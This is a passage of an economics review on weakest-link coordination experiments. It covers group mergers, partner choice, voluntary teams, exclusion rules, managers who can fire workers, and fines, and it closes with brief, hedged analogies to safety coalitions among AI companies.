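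The groups of three varied as Fehr had wanted. By the tenth period, 13 of the 68 had a minimum of 40, 24 had a minimum of 0, and the rest were in between. Fehr then ranked the four groups in each session by their latest minimum and merged the best with the third and the second with the last. The players had not known they would be merged. Before they continued, each group learned its partner's latest minimum but not how Fehr had matched them. The new groups of six played another ten periods, and after each one the players saw everyone's efforts as well as the minimum.

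Fehr calls the top two groups in each session high-effort and the bottom two low-effort. These labels are relative, and at most 13 of the 34 high-effort groups had reached the efficient equilibrium, so many mergers joined a poor group to a mediocre one.

Where players could not communicate, the merged groups began surprisingly well. Only a tenth had a minimum of 0 in their first period. Fehr contrasts this with earlier experiments in which over 70 percent of new groups of six started at the lowest level. Most members of low-effort groups immediately raised their effort, evidently encouraged by news of a better group, although about 20 percent did not raise it at all and another 30 percent raised it by only one step. Among members of high-effort groups, 55 percent kept their effort the same and 20 percent increased it.

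It did not encourage all of them enough. The minimum was fairly high for two periods and then fell, and most of these groups settled on a low equilibrium. After the merger, their members earned an average of 210 points per period, only slightly more than the 200 they would all have earned by choosing 0. Fehr also examined nine groups without communication in which the better half had previously reached at least 30. If the merged groups had adopted the better half's standard, their minimum should have been higher than the average of the two halves' earlier minima. Fehr found no significant difference, although nine groups are too few to rule out a moderate one.

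Fehr attributes the decline to the persistence of bad precedents. Group size may explain part of it, because the merger doubled the number of players while mixing their histories. Even a player completely sure of two old partners would have had to be about 86 percent sure of each of the three newcomers to prefer choosing 40 over 0. Mergers between equally successful groups would help separate the two causes, but Fehr's procedure avoided such matches as far as it could. As a rough comparison, five of Weber's nine groups with informed entrants were still at 7 when they reached six members. Those groups had added people one at a time, and the entrants had no history of failure. Weber's payoffs also made high choices less risky, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from the entrants' history.

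A merger can also be difficult when both groups have been successful but have learned different ways of doing the same thing. Fehr describes an experiment by Weber and Camerer (2003) in which one person repeatedly described pictures to another, who had to guess which ones they were, and both earned more if they finished quickly. Each group developed its own shorthand for the pictures. After a merger, this shorthand was useless to the newcomers, and the task took longer.

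### What the players foresaw

In 16 of the merged groups, players could pay to communicate. All six members voted on whether to pay after learning the other group's latest minimum, and the computer carried out one randomly chosen member's vote. If the group paid, each player announced a nonbinding intended effort before every period, and everyone saw how many people had announced each number. The fee was 20 points per player per period, less than the 30 points that each player gains when the whole group raises its effort by one step.

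Of the 96 players, 49 voted to communicate. Support was strongest among those who had seen the most failure.

| Player's effort in the last period before the merger | Share voting to pay for communication |
|---|---|
| Below 20 | 69% |
| 20 | 38% |
| Above 20 | 36% |

Players' votes did not depend detectably on the minimum of the group they were about to join. A player from a good group was about as likely to vote against communication whether the newcomers had done badly or fairly well. Weber's theory implies that players should use this information, since it indicates how much doubt the newcomers are likely to bring.

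A player who voted against communication may have expected an easy merger, or may have thought the announcements would be worthless, which was an equally good reason to save the fee. But the high-effort players behaved as though they were confident, since three quarters of them maintained or raised their effort when they could not communicate. In a questionnaire, they also rated coordination as easier than the low-effort players did, and several wrote that they could not understand why anyone would choose 0. They answered after the game, so their answers may partly reflect how it had gone.

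Incumbents this confident would not need a quota or an exam to reassure them, but their confidence may last only until they see a merger or an entry go wrong. Fehr's players had not seen that happen when they voted. In a group that admits newcomers repeatedly, people can see the minimum fall and begin to expect it, as they did in Weber's session 1. Neither Fehr nor Weber directly tested whether seeing such failures reduces incumbents' confidence.

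Communication raised earnings by far more than its fee. Fehr also ran a treatment in which players could send announcements for free and without a vote. Average earnings per period, after any fee, were as follows.

| Communication after the merger | Average points per period |
|---|---|
| None, with no vote | 210 |
| None, after a vote | 220 |
| Free, with no vote | 254 |
| Paid, after a vote | 281 |

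With the fee, nobody could earn more than 300, so groups that paid to communicate earned close to the maximum. They reached high effort immediately, while groups with free announcements took several periods or never reached it. In the first period of free communication, 31 percent of announcements were untrue, mostly because players promised more effort than they then made. One period later, the share of true announcements had risen to 87 percent in the groups that later succeeded and fallen to 50 percent in those that failed. The members of a failed group never all announced the same number.

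Fehr suggests that players trusted the announcements more when they had chosen to communicate. The vote may also have selected groups that were more receptive to announcements. The computer picked one member's vote at random, so groups with more supporters of communication were more likely to get it, and supporters may take announcements more seriously. This makes the comparison between free and paid communication less certain than the finding that groups with either did better than groups with none.

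High-effort players often did not recognize how much the announcements had contributed to their success. In the groups that coordinated well after the merger, 58 percent of players gave some other reason, such as trust or the ease of the task. On a scale from 1 to 5, high-effort players rated the importance of the announcements at 2.8 on average, while low-effort players rated it at almost 4. Weber's four managers also all added people too quickly at first. Together, these results suggest that those in charge of a successful group may be poor judges of how much protection it needs. If the same is true of AI companies, the founders of a safety coalition who have the best records may be the least willing to pay for joint procedures before others join, though this is an inference from students' votes about a small fee.

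In some sessions Fehr surprised the groups with another vote and five more periods. Only 28 percent of players in the unsuccessful groups now voted to communicate. None of these groups got to communicate, and none recovered. The reported percentages imply that there were just three such groups, and with so little support there was more than a one-in-three chance that the computer would pick someone who opposed communication in all three. The vote is more informative than that outcome, since most of these players still opposed communication after failing together for ten periods. They also had no other remedy, because nobody in a merged group could leave it or refuse to play with a member who kept choosing low numbers.

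## Choosing partners: groups of eight and twenty-four

Outside the laboratory, people can often refuse to deal with someone whose low effort would hurt them. A network administrator may block a badly protected computer, and a researcher may stop writing papers with a careless colleague. Riedl and colleagues let players choose their partners in a weakest-link game with groups of 8 and 24. Most of these groups reached the efficient equilibrium, even though they started at full size.

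### Choosing an effort and partners together

The experiment took place at Maastricht University, mostly with students of business and economics. Each group kept the same members for 30 periods. In every period, players chose an effort from 1 to 7 and, at the same time, proposed to interact with as many or as few of the other members as they liked. Two players interacted only if each proposed it to the other. Each player then earned, in points,

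(number of partners ÷ number of other members) × (20 × minimum − 10 × own effort + 60)

The minimum is the lowest effort among the player and their partners, not the whole group. The second bracket contains van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs, with one point for each cent. If everyone interacts with everyone else, the fraction equals one and the game is the ordinary weakest-link game, which other groups played for comparison.

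The fraction gives players a reason to want many partners. Without it, they could avoid most of the risk at no cost by interacting with one reliable person. Riedl and colleagues defend the fraction with examples, such as countries that gain from having more trade and travel links. They admit that extra partners would eventually stop being useful, but the game has no such limit.

In the experiment, low effort harmed only direct partners. Suppose B chooses an effort of 1, and G accepts B as a partner while A does not. G earns less, but A can keep interacting with G and lose nothing. In an epidemic, a disease might still reach A through G. Riedl and colleagues reply that this is unlikely if careful countries keep contact only with each other, but their players never had to worry about their partners' partners.

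Players knew each other only by letters, but the letters stayed the same, and everyone could look up every other member's choices in all earlier periods. This exposed low choices and let even people who had cut a player off see if that player later improved.

### When exclusion pays

A player choosing 7 in a group of eight might expect some of the others to choose a low number and the rest to choose 7. The player can put up with the low performers, exclude them, or match their low effort. The next table shows the player's earnings for the period, rounded to whole points.

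| Low performers | Keep them, stay at 7 | Exclude them, stay at 7 | Keep them, match their effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 1 | 10 | 111 | 70 |
| Three at 1 | 10 | 74 | 70 |
| Four at 1 | 10 | 56 | 70 |
| One at 5 | 90 | 111 | 110 |
| Three at 5 | 90 | 74 | 110 |
| One at 6 | 110 | 111 | 120 |

A player at 7 who keeps one partner at 1 earns only 10 points. Excluding that partner leaves six of the seven possible partners, all at 7, and earns the player six sevenths of 130, or about 111. With three partners at 5, however, the player earns 90 by staying at 7 and keeping them. Excluding them leaves only four partners and earns four sevenths of 130, or about 74. That is 16 points less than keeping them and staying at 7, and 36 less than keeping them and moving down to 5.

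Excluding the three may still raise the player's earnings later. If they respond by moving up to 7 and the player takes them back, everyone earns 130 points per period instead of the 110 they would earn at 5. The extra 20 points per period make up for the lost 36 within two periods.

An excluded player loses more than the players who exclude them. Someone who chooses 1 and has seven partners earns 70 points. If five of those partners break off, this falls to 20, and a player without partners earns nothing. Even the worst outcome with all seven partners, in which a player chooses 7 and somebody else chooses 1, earns 10 points. An excluded player therefore has good reason to do whatever brings partners back.

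In a group of 24, each partner accounts for only a twenty-third of a player's earnings, so excluding one person reduces them only slightly. A player who excludes a single partner choosing 6 earns about 124 points, compared with 120 from matching that partner. In a group of eight, matching earns more. When partners choose 1, a player does better by excluding them than by matching them as long as there are no more than ten in the larger group or three in the smaller one, which is a little over 40 percent of the possible partners in both cases. A larger group makes the ordinary weakest-link game much harder, but it does not make it harder to exclude a given share of the members.

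### A prediction of the worst outcome

In theory, partner choice makes the coordination problem worse, because it adds a huge number of equilibria. For example, a group could split into isolated circles, each with its own effort level, and nobody would gain by changing alone. Riedl and colleagues narrowed down the equilibria using stochastic stability, which assumes that players choose what would have been best against the others' last choices, but occasionally make mistakes. As mistakes become rarer, the group spends nearly all its time in the equilibria that are hardest to upset. In both versions of the game, only one equilibrium remains, in which everybody interacts with everybody else and chooses 1.

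The payoffs in a group of eight help explain this. If everyone is at 7 and one player slips to 6, a short-sighted partner earns more by following (120) than by excluding that player (111). The same holds at every lower level, down to a group at 2 with one member who slips to 1, where following earns 70 and excluding earns about 69. One mistake at a time is therefore enough to bring the group down, but getting back up takes several at once. If everyone is at 1, a short-sighted player will switch to 7 only when at least four of the other seven have already done so.

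Riedl and colleagues expected their players to be less short-sighted than this. They thought that people who cared about the group's earnings, or about their own future earnings, would keep their effort high and exclude low performers until those players improved. This prediction was better than the one that assumed short-sighted players.

### Results with and without partner choice

| | 8 members, ordinary game | 8 members, partner choice | 24 members, ordinary game | 24 members, partner choice |
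|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 8 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Average effort | 4.00 | 6.85 | 1.78 | 6.83 |
| Average minimum in the whole group | 2.93 | 6.27 | 1.00 | 5.41 |
| Group's earnings per period | 630 | 913 | 1,493 | 2,444 |
| Highest possible earnings | 1,040 | 1,040 | 3,120 | 3,120 |

In the groups of eight, players started at about the same level in both versions, with an average effort of 5.66 in the ordinary game and 5.99 with partner choice. The share of players choosing an effort of 7 then fell from 64 percent to about 30 percent in the ordinary game, but rose from about 60 percent to nearly 100 percent with partner choice. Since the opening efforts were similar, this difference came from how players reacted to each other afterwards.

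Nine of the ten groups with partner choice reached a minimum effort of 7 within ten periods. In the tenth group, the average effort stayed at 6 or above from the tenth period on. Earnings then stayed close to the maximum until just before the end, when one or more players in six of the groups lowered their effort. The averages in the table are lower because they include the early periods, when players were still excluding each other.

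Three of the ordinary groups of eight coordinated on 7 from the thirteenth period to the twenty-fourth, better than most earlier groups of this size had managed. Four others quickly approached 1, and one ended with a minimum of 3. The average minima in the two versions differ statistically significantly even when each group is counted as a single observation (p = 0.003).

Partner choice made a larger difference in groups of 24. Without it, the minimum was 1 in every period, and by the thirteenth period at least 90 percent of players were choosing 1 or 2. With it, nearly 99 percent or more chose 7 from the ninth period until the last, when the share dropped to 90 percent.

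Some of this gap was there from the start. In the first period, 65 percent of players in the large groups with partner choice chose 7, compared with 44 percent in the ordinary large groups, a significant difference. Players may have seen right away how useful it would be to exclude people from such a large group, or the samples may have differed by chance. The starting difference can't explain the rest of the gap, because effort then rose in the groups with partner choice and fell in the ordinary ones.

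Each version had only three groups. All three with partner choice did better than all three without it, which would happen by chance one time in 20. A two-tailed test doubles this, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10. The size of the difference is more convincing than the test, but it comes from only 72 people in each version, all at one university.

### Who excluded whom

Riedl and colleagues followed pairs of players in the groups of eight over three periods at a time. They compared the two players' efforts in the first period, checked whether one excluded the other in the second, and looked at how the excluded player responded in the third.

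| Player's effort compared with the partner's | Partner excluded the player in the next period | Excluded players who then raised their effort |
|---|---|---|
| At least as high | 0.6% (89 of 14,738) | 14% |
| Lower, but not the lowest among the partner's partners | 23.6% (21 of 89) | 81% |
| Lower, and the lowest among the partner's partners | 38.5% (105 of 273) | 72% |

Players mostly excluded people who did worse than they did, especially those who set their minimum. They were still fairly tolerant, since a partner kept even the lowest performer more than 60 percent of the time. But a low performer usually had several partners, so almost every low performer lost at least one. If each of seven partners independently had a 38.5 percent chance of breaking off, the chance that all seven would stay was about 3 percent.

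For the same reason, the data on pairs cannot prove that exclusion made people try harder. Riedl and colleagues could not test whether low performers would have raised their effort anyway, because too few of them avoided exclusion altogether. The better evidence comes from the ordinary groups, where nobody could exclude anyone and effort fell.

Few excluded players took offence. Between 86 and 90 percent of the low performers proposed to interact again with the person who had just excluded them. Surprisingly, 89 of the 215 exclusions affected players who had tried at least as hard as the partner who excluded them. Such exclusions were rare relative to the number of opportunities for them, and they evidently did not discourage these players much, since 83 percent left their effort unchanged.

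In 52 percent of the cases in which players excluded at least one partner, they earned less in that period as a result. Riedl and colleagues compare this to public goods experiments in which people pay to punish free riders. Players may also have excluded partners to earn more later, as in the example of the three partners at 5, and the data do not separate this motive from punishment.

Exclusion soon became unnecessary. In the groups of eight, 78 percent of pairs interacted in the first period and 74 percent in the third, but at least 94 percent did in every period from the ninth on. Someone who watched only the later periods would have seen everyone cooperating with everyone and might have concluded that exclusion played no part. Riedl and colleagues warn that people can easily make the same mistake outside the laboratory, where a successful group may depend on a threat of exclusion that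 nobody needs to carry out. *Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem* (2021) describes a similar pattern in another coordination game where the efficient choice is risky. Most players with fixed partners quickly settled on the inefficient outcome, while those who could choose their partners moved to the efficient one after only a few exclusions.

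### A core that forms inside a large group

The share of pairs that interacted fell further in the large groups than in the small ones, from 88 percent in the first period to 59 percent in the third, and then rose to at least 97 percent from the eleventh period on. Players with fewer partners earned less, and the large groups with partner choice did not overtake those without it in total earnings until the sixth period.

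Riedl and colleagues point out that in both their experiment and Weber's, a set of high performers gains members while keeping its standard. But Riedl's players managed their own growth, with no timetable and no agreement on who belonged. Different players could have different partners, and a player's circle could shrink as well as grow. The people who came back had just chosen low numbers, so in that respect they were a harder case than Weber's entrants. But players could test them one partner at a time, and exclude them again if they regretted taking them back.

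One player in a group of 24 kept lowering their effort after the others had settled on 7. Some members became reluctant to interact with this player and eventually stopped for good. On average, only 5 of the 23 others proposed interacting with the player in each period, while everybody else received about 21 proposals. The low effort hurt only those who still accepted the player, whereas without partner choice it would have set the minimum for all 24. From the eleventh period on, the large groups' average earnings almost never fell below 95 percent of the maximum.

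### Whether exclusion has to hurt

Exclusion may work by putting pressure on low performers, who lose money when partners leave them, and by protecting high performers, who no longer have to lower their effort to avoid a loss. Both happened together in the 2011 experiment. The version that Riedl and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2016 adds a treatment in which exclusion did not materially harm the excluded player, and partner choice still improved efficiency.

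Financial pressure is therefore not essential. Protection from low performers may be enough to stop high performers from giving up, and low performers may then follow their example. Low performers may also dislike being left out even when it costs them nothing. If this result carried over to AI companies, a safety coalition might have some influence on a company that had little to gain from joining. That is an inference, and it assumes that the members could protect themselves from the company's low standards by leaving it out.

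The published article also reports that the results held when Riedl and colleagues changed what players knew and how payoffs depended on the number of partners. The payoff check matters because a player in the original game who loses half their partners also pays only half the cost of their effort, whereas a company's own safety work does not usually get cheaper when it loses a partner. The 2011 paper mentions an alternative in which only the benefits depend on the number of partners. If only the return on the minimum did, a player at 7 who excluded one partner at 1 would earn 110 points, almost the same as before, so the incentive to exclude would hardly change. But a player who chose 1 and lost every partner would still have 50 points, so low performers would face less pressure.

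All these players could reconsider every partner in every period without paying a fee. *Highly flexible neighborhood promotes efficient coordination* (Riyanto and Teh, 2020) also presents experimental evidence that such flexibility helps. People often have less freedom to choose their partners. Riedl and colleagues give the example of someone who can get away from one bad neighbour only by moving, and so loses the good neighbours too. Similarly, an employee may be able to choose a team but not its members. Riedl and colleagues left such cases, and the effect of charging people to end a partnership, for later research.

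### Teams in groups that cannot exclude anyone

On Hirshleifer's island, people can't avoid a flood from a neighbour's low dike by refusing to deal with that neighbour. Caparrós, Blanco and colleagues (2020) asked whether voluntary teams could help here in *Team Formation in Coordination Games with Fixed Neighborhoods*. Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025) report the experiment in full in *Institution formation in weakest-link games* and call the teams institutions. If one careless AI developer could cause an accident that harmed all the others, AI companies would be closer to this case than to the one with partner choice, though this comparison is again an inference.

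The experiment took place at the University of Innsbruck with 272 participants in groups of eight. All groups first played ten periods of an ordinary weakest-link game. They then played ten more, in which half of the groups could form a team each period. Players in these groups said whether they wanted to join, learned how many others did, and then had to confirm. If any volunteer backed out, no team formed. Each member of a confirmed team proposed a number, and the computer played the lowest proposal for every member. Players outside the team chose their own numbers at the same time. Everyone's earnings still depended on the lowest number in the whole group.

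When all eight join the team, a member who proposes 7 runs no risk of making more effort than the others, because the computer lowers everyone's effort to the lowest proposal. In a smaller team, members still run this risk, but only from the people who stayed out.

Some groups played with the same payoffs as Riedl and colleagues' groups of eight. Others played a riskier version, in which anyone who chose more than the group's minimum earned nothing. In that version, a player who thinks someone may choose 6 instead of 7 should choose 7 only if the chance that all the others will choose 7 is at least 92 percent, compared with 50 percent with the other payoffs.

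| Payoffs | Average minimum without teams, periods 11–20 | Average minimum with teams, periods 11–20 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.48 | 4.43 | 0.01 |
| Riskier | 1.67 | 3.54 | 0.13 |

With the standard payoffs, teams helped considerably by stopping the decline that continued in the ordinary groups, but they did not bring the groups to 7. The improvement in the riskier version is not statistically significant, partly because one ordinary group chose 7 in all 20 periods. Without that group, the difference in minima becomes significant (p = 0.03), but this is weak evidence because Caparrós and colleagues had already seen how the group played when they excluded it.

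Players were eager to form teams. With the standard payoffs, at least two people volunteered in all 90 cases, and 80 of these teams went ahead, 41 of them with all eight members. When somebody stayed out, the volunteers still confirmed the team 85 percent of the time. In the riskier version, where a single outsider could cost them everything, they did so only 9 percent of the time, but they confirmed 45 of the 46 teams that everyone had offered to join.

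Even the complete teams fell short of 7, with an average minimum of about 5.6 with the standard payoffs and 5.5 with the riskier ones. Members had nothing to lose by proposing 7, so strategic uncertainty doesn't easily explain the shortfall. Caparrós and colleagues explain it with a model in which people sometimes make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. One mistaken proposal was enough to lower the whole team's effort. Members saw only the lowest proposal, not who had made it.

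Exclusion may not explain all of the gap between the average minimum of 4.43 in these groups and the 6.27 in the groups of eight that had partner choice. The payoffs and the group size were the same, but two other differences could each account for part of the gap. Riedl and colleagues' players could choose partners from the beginning, whereas the players in Innsbruck had already been through ten periods of mostly declining effort. Riedl and colleagues' players could also see what every individual did, while those in Innsbruck saw much less about each other.

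Caparrós and colleagues prefer teams partly because they regard exclusion as coercive. Exclusion may also be politically unacceptable, and in a family business or a close community it may do too much social harm. Their teams avoid coercion by letting people stay out and by never forcing a member to do more than they proposed. But the computer chose members' numbers for them, so they could not break their word. A real coalition that wanted the same protection would need a way to ensure that its members kept their agreements.

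## Exclusion by a rule or by a manager

Riedl and colleagues' players could choose whom to avoid. Most employees can't, because a rule or a manager determines who stays on the team. Under Jack Welch, General Electric dismissed the bottom 10 percent of its employees every year, and *Excludability* (Croson, Fatas and colleagues, 2015) cites an estimate that 20 percent of US firms use some kind of forced ranking. The paper tests a mild version of this practice, in which the lowest contributor to a team loses their share of what the team produces.

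### A rule against the lowest contributor

The experiment took place at the University of Valencia with 272 economics students in fixed teams of four. In each round, every player had 50 cents and chose how much to contribute to the team. A player then earned, in cents,

50 − own contribution + 2 × team output

Team output was the average, minimum or maximum of the four contributions, depending on the session. The average rule creates an ordinary public-good game, in which each cent contributed returns only half a cent to the contributor. The minimum rule creates a weakest-link game in which effort costs half of its return, as in Weber's experiment. The maximum rule is Hirshleifer's best-shot rule.

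Some teams played without exclusion. In the others, the lowest contributor received no share of the team's output in that round. The lost share either disappeared or went to the remaining members in equal parts. Players who tied for the lowest contribution all lost their shares, unless all four members had contributed the same amount. Croson and colleagues point out that such a rule requires little information. Someone has to be able to rank the contributions, but nobody has to measure them exactly or decide in advance how low is too low.

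Teams played ten rounds and then, to their surprise, ten more. The next table shows what share of the 50 cents players contributed, averaged over all 20 rounds.

| Team output | No exclusion | Exclusion, share lost | Exclusion, share redistributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 31% | 88% | 97% |
| Highest contribution | 35% | 99% | 94% |
| Lowest contribution | 22% | 44% | 77% |

Exclusion alone brought contributions close to the full amount under the average and maximum rules. Under the maximum rule this was partly wasteful, since a single full contribution would have produced the same output. Under the minimum rule, contributions doubled but stayed below half of the full amount, and they rose much further only when the others received the excluded player's share.

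### Why redistribution mattered under the minimum rule

Suppose three players contribute 30 cents and the fourth contributes 15. The players would earn the following amounts, in cents.

| Team output | Low contributor, no exclusion | Low contributor, excluded | Each of the others, share lost | Each of the others, share redistributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (26.25) | 87.5 | 35 | 72.5 | 90 |
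| Highest (30) | 95 | 35 | 80 | 100 |
| Lowest (15) | 65 | 35 | 50 | 60 |

Exclusion costs the low contributor a lot under all three rules. The other players still do well under the average and maximum rules, because their contributions keep the output high. Under the minimum rule, they each earn 50 cents, which they could have had by contributing nothing, because the excluded player's 15 cents still determine the size of the output even though that player has lost a share of it.

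This is an important difference from partner choice, where a player who cuts off a low performer is no longer affected by that person's effort. If the team in the example could leave the low contributor out of the calculation, the minimum would rise to 30 and the other three would earn 80 cents each. Redistribution gives them only 10 cents more, but that puts them above the 50 cents they could have kept.

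Redistribution also rewards a player for moving up first. If all four contribute 15 cents, each earns 65. A player who goes up to 16 is then the only one to keep a share. If the other three shares are lost, this player earns 64 cents, one less than before. If they are redistributed, the player receives all four and earns 154. Any equal contribution is therefore an equilibrium when shares are lost, but with redistribution the only equilibria are zero and the full 50 cents. Zero remains an equilibrium because a team with no output has nothing to redistribute.

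The first two rounds show how exclusion alone failed. More than three quarters of the players who had avoided exclusion under the minimum rule earned less than 50 cents. The excluded players raised their average contribution from 13 cents in the first round to 38 in the second. But those who had avoided exclusion lowered their average contribution from 37 cents to 27, and the largest cuts, of about 74 percent, brought the minimum down. With redistribution, the excluded players also contributed more, while the others stayed at about 31 cents.

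The evidence that redistribution raised contributions more than exclusion alone is fairly good but not conclusive. Contributions were clearly higher with redistribution than without any exclusion (p < 0.001), but the evidence that they were higher than with exclusion alone is weaker (p = 0.067). Only six teams played with exclusion alone under the minimum rule. In the second ten rounds, four of them moved towards zero and two towards full contributions. None of the equilibrium models that Croson and colleagues considered predicted such a strong effect of redistribution.

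### A manager who can replace workers

A manager can remove a low performer from the work itself, which Croson and colleagues' rule could not do. In *Team production benefits from a permanent fear of exclusion*, Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof (2018) asked whether this power helps, and whether the benefit lasts once workers are safe from exclusion. Their 2015 working paper describes the experiment in detail.

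At the University of Amsterdam, 444 participants played 30 rounds of a weakest-link game. Each group had six workers, a manager and, where firing was possible, three unemployed people. The workers chose an effort from 1 to 9, and the lowest determined the firm's output, which could not exceed 7. In each round the players earned, in points,

worker: 50 + 20 × output − 10 × own effort

manager: 50 + 20 × output − 20 × number of workers fired

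An unemployed person received 30 points. The manager could fire up to three workers at a time but could not choose which unemployed people replaced them, since replacement was automatic. A fired worker might later get another job. Each firing cost the manager as much as one step of output was worth in a round, so a manager whose new worker raised output by one step recovered that cost in one round.

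Workers had one of four contracts. Under the first, the manager could fire them after any round, and under the second, only after every third round. Under the third, workers were on probation for their first five rounds in a job and then became permanent. Under the fourth, the manager could never fire anyone. For each contract, the manager could see every worker's exact effort in six groups, and chance distorted what the manager saw in another six. The table gives the average efforts.

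| When the manager could fire | Exact, rounds 1–15 | Exact, rounds 16–30 | With noise, rounds 1–15 | With noise, rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every round | 6.71 | 7.01 | 6.49 | 7.19 |
| After every third round | 6.32 | 6.66 | 5.68 | 5.34 |
| During probation only | 5.32 | 3.72 | 5.83 | 3.93 |
| Never | 4.04 | 3.03 | 3.69 | 2.02 |

When information was exact and the manager could fire workers after every round, groups earned 99.8 percent of the possible maximum in the second half, even after the cost of firing. Groups whose manager could not fire anyone earned 59 percent. Workers also earned more when the manager could fire them at any time.

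All six managers with exact information fired at least one worker in the early rounds, typically when output was below 6, and nearly always picked low performers. After the tenth round they hardly fired anybody. Fired workers who got another job raised their effort from 74 percent of their colleagues' to 98 percent. Workers who had kept their jobs also raised their effort after seeing someone else fired, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad workers with better ones.

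### What happened after probation

Most groups did not learn to coordinate during probation and then continue by themselves, even though the efficient outcome is an equilibrium. In the first round after becoming permanent, workers reduced their effort by 1.1 steps on average with exact information and by 1.8 with noise. By the second half of the experiment, groups with probation did not differ significantly from groups whose managers could never fire anyone.

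Kopányi-Peuker and colleagues explain the drop by separating two reasons for working hard. A worker on probation wants to match the lowest effort they expect from the others, but also wants to work hard enough not to be fired. Becoming permanent removes the second reason. The first workers to become permanent had been trying harder than their colleagues, possibly because they were more afraid of losing their jobs. Once they were safe, they cut back further than the others and became the new weakest link. Later workers who became permanent tended to follow their example.

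Some managers saw the danger and fired good workers just before their probation ended. One manager with exact information kept the whole workforce on probation this way throughout the experiment. This preserved the manager's power, but workers could no longer secure their jobs by working hard.

Two of the six groups with probation and exact information did well, keeping their average effort at about 7, while three averaged about 1 and one was in between. A temporary threat can therefore be enough, but it is unreliable. Salmon and Weber's entry exam was just as temporary and still worked, but their entrants were joining a group that already did well. The Amsterdam workers had only a few rounds to establish a standard before the threat that supported it was gone.

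A coalition of AI companies that examined candidates carefully and then made their membership permanent would resemble the probation contract in this respect. This is an inference, and companies might keep to a standard for reasons the students lacked, such as reputation or the law.

### When the manager cannot see exactly

In half of the groups, what each worker produced depended partly on chance. In the middle of the scale, a worker's output equalled their effort half of the time, was one step higher or lower 45 percent of the time, and was two steps off in the remaining 5 percent. The manager saw only what each worker had produced. If all six workers chose 7, there was an 82 percent chance that at least one would produce less than 7.

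Noise also changed the workers' incentives. If everyone else chooses 7, a worker who goes down to 6 saves 10 points. Without noise, the worker loses 20 points from the lower output, but with noise the average loss is less than 7, because a colleague's bad luck may lower the output anyway. In a single round, each worker is therefore better off doing slightly less than the others, and the only equilibrium in which all choose the same effort is at 1. This makes the game more like a prisoner's dilemma, so one might expect the manager's threat to matter more and to be harder to use fairly.

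When the manager could fire workers after every round, the workers nevertheless tried as hard with noise as without it. In the second half they chose an effort of 8 in 36 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent without noise, to protect the output against bad luck. Managers were more lenient and tended to fire workers when output fell below 5 instead of 6, but they still fired people occasionally in later rounds, when managers with exact information had almost stopped. Groups with noise earned 90 percent of the maximum in the second half, and nearly all of the shortfall came from bad luck.

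The published article describes the results as robust to noise, but this is less clear for the contract that allowed firing only after every third round. Kopányi-Peuker and colleagues had thought this contract might help when information was poor, because managers would see more of a worker's record before judging it. But in the second half, groups with this contract earned 68 percent of the maximum with noise and 90 percent without it, a significant difference (p = 0.02). Frequent chances to fire seem to have made up for inaccurate information, though this is quite uncertain with only six groups per version.

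The managers also still had quite good information. They saw a separate figure for each worker, which was never off by more than two steps, and they knew how often the figures were wrong. When a result was bad, they always knew whose work had caused it.

### Fines in groups of eight

Members can also punish a low performer without excluding anyone. *Punishment Fosters Efficiency in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Le Lec, Matthey and Rydval, 2012), a working paper from Jena, reports an experiment with fines that started from a harder position than the other two. Groups of eight students first played eight rounds of an ordinary weakest-link game, with the same ratio of cost to return that van Huyck and colleagues used. Most groups had fallen to low effort by the end of those rounds. The experimenters then let 12 groups use fines for another eight rounds, while another 12 could only express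 disapproval and 8 continued as before.

After each round, players saw an anonymous list of everyone's efforts and could assign points to any of them. With fines, each point cost the sender 10 cents and the target 20 cents. Suppose seven players choose an effort of 7 and one chooses 1. The low performer earns €1.40 and each of the others €0.20. If the other seven each spend 10 cents to assign the low performer one point, the low performer loses the entire €1.40. A player who expects such fines is therefore better off choosing 7, even if they think somebody else will choose 1.

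Every member benefits when a low performer improves, so each would prefer that someone else pay for the fine. In the first round with fines, 44 percent of players assigned penalty points anyway, but by the last round only 9 percent did. About 90 percent of the points went to players who had put in less effort than the sender.

| Version | Average effort, last round | Groups with a higher minimum in the last round than eight rounds earlier |
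|---|---|---|
| Fines | 3.9 | 8 of 12 |
| Disapproval only | 2.6 | 2 of 12 |
| No change | 2.1 | 0 of 8 |

By the end, the minimum had risen significantly more with fines than in either of the other versions. About a third of the groups with fines reached or nearly reached the best outcome, a rare recovery for groups of this size. But four of the six groups that had fallen to the lowest level returned to it despite the fines.

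Disapproval had no lasting effect, although players assigned 12,766 points of it and only 657 points of fines. Half of the disapproval came from players who had chosen 1 and was aimed at others who had also chosen 1. Many recipients said afterwards that the points had made no difference to them, whereas most people who had been fined said they had raised their effort.

In the first round with fines, players kept only 30 percent of the maximum earnings after paying and receiving fines, compared with 47 percent before them. Over all eight rounds, the fines cancelled out the gain from better coordination, so players earned about as much as in the first part of the experiment. Players in the unchanged groups earned slightly more than before, because they wasted less effort once they had settled on a low level. In the last round, however, players with fines took home about 70 percent of the maximum,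 significantly more than those in the unchanged groups, so fines might have paid off over a longer period.

*Punishing the weakest link* (Le Lec, Matthey and Rydval, 2023) is a later version of the study, published in *Theory and Decision*. Efforts were much higher in Amsterdam, but the groups there also had fewer workers, no history of failure and almost four times as many rounds in which to use the threat of firing. The results therefore do not show that firing works better than fining.

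### Which conditions mattered

Under the rule in Croson and colleagues' experiment, a low contributor lost the same amount whether or not it went to the others. Low contributors gave more in both versions, so the loss was large enough to influence them. The versions differed in what everyone else gained by staying. This fits Riedl and colleagues' later finding that partner choice helps even when exclusion doesn't materially harm the excluded. A group that concentrates on making exclusion painful may neglect the members it most needs to keep, who already contribute a lot and may be losing money by doing so.

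An excluded person also loses more when the group is doing well. A worker in a firm at 7 earned 120 points and lost 90 by becoming unemployed, while a worker in a firm at 1 earned 60 and lost only 30. Under Croson and colleagues' minimum rule, an excluded person loses nothing if the group's output is zero. Exclusion is therefore a stronger threat in an already successful group, which is a reason to introduce it before standards fall. A fine can hurt as much in a failing group as in a successful one, which may help explain why some groups in Jena recovered, although Le Lec and colleagues did not test this.

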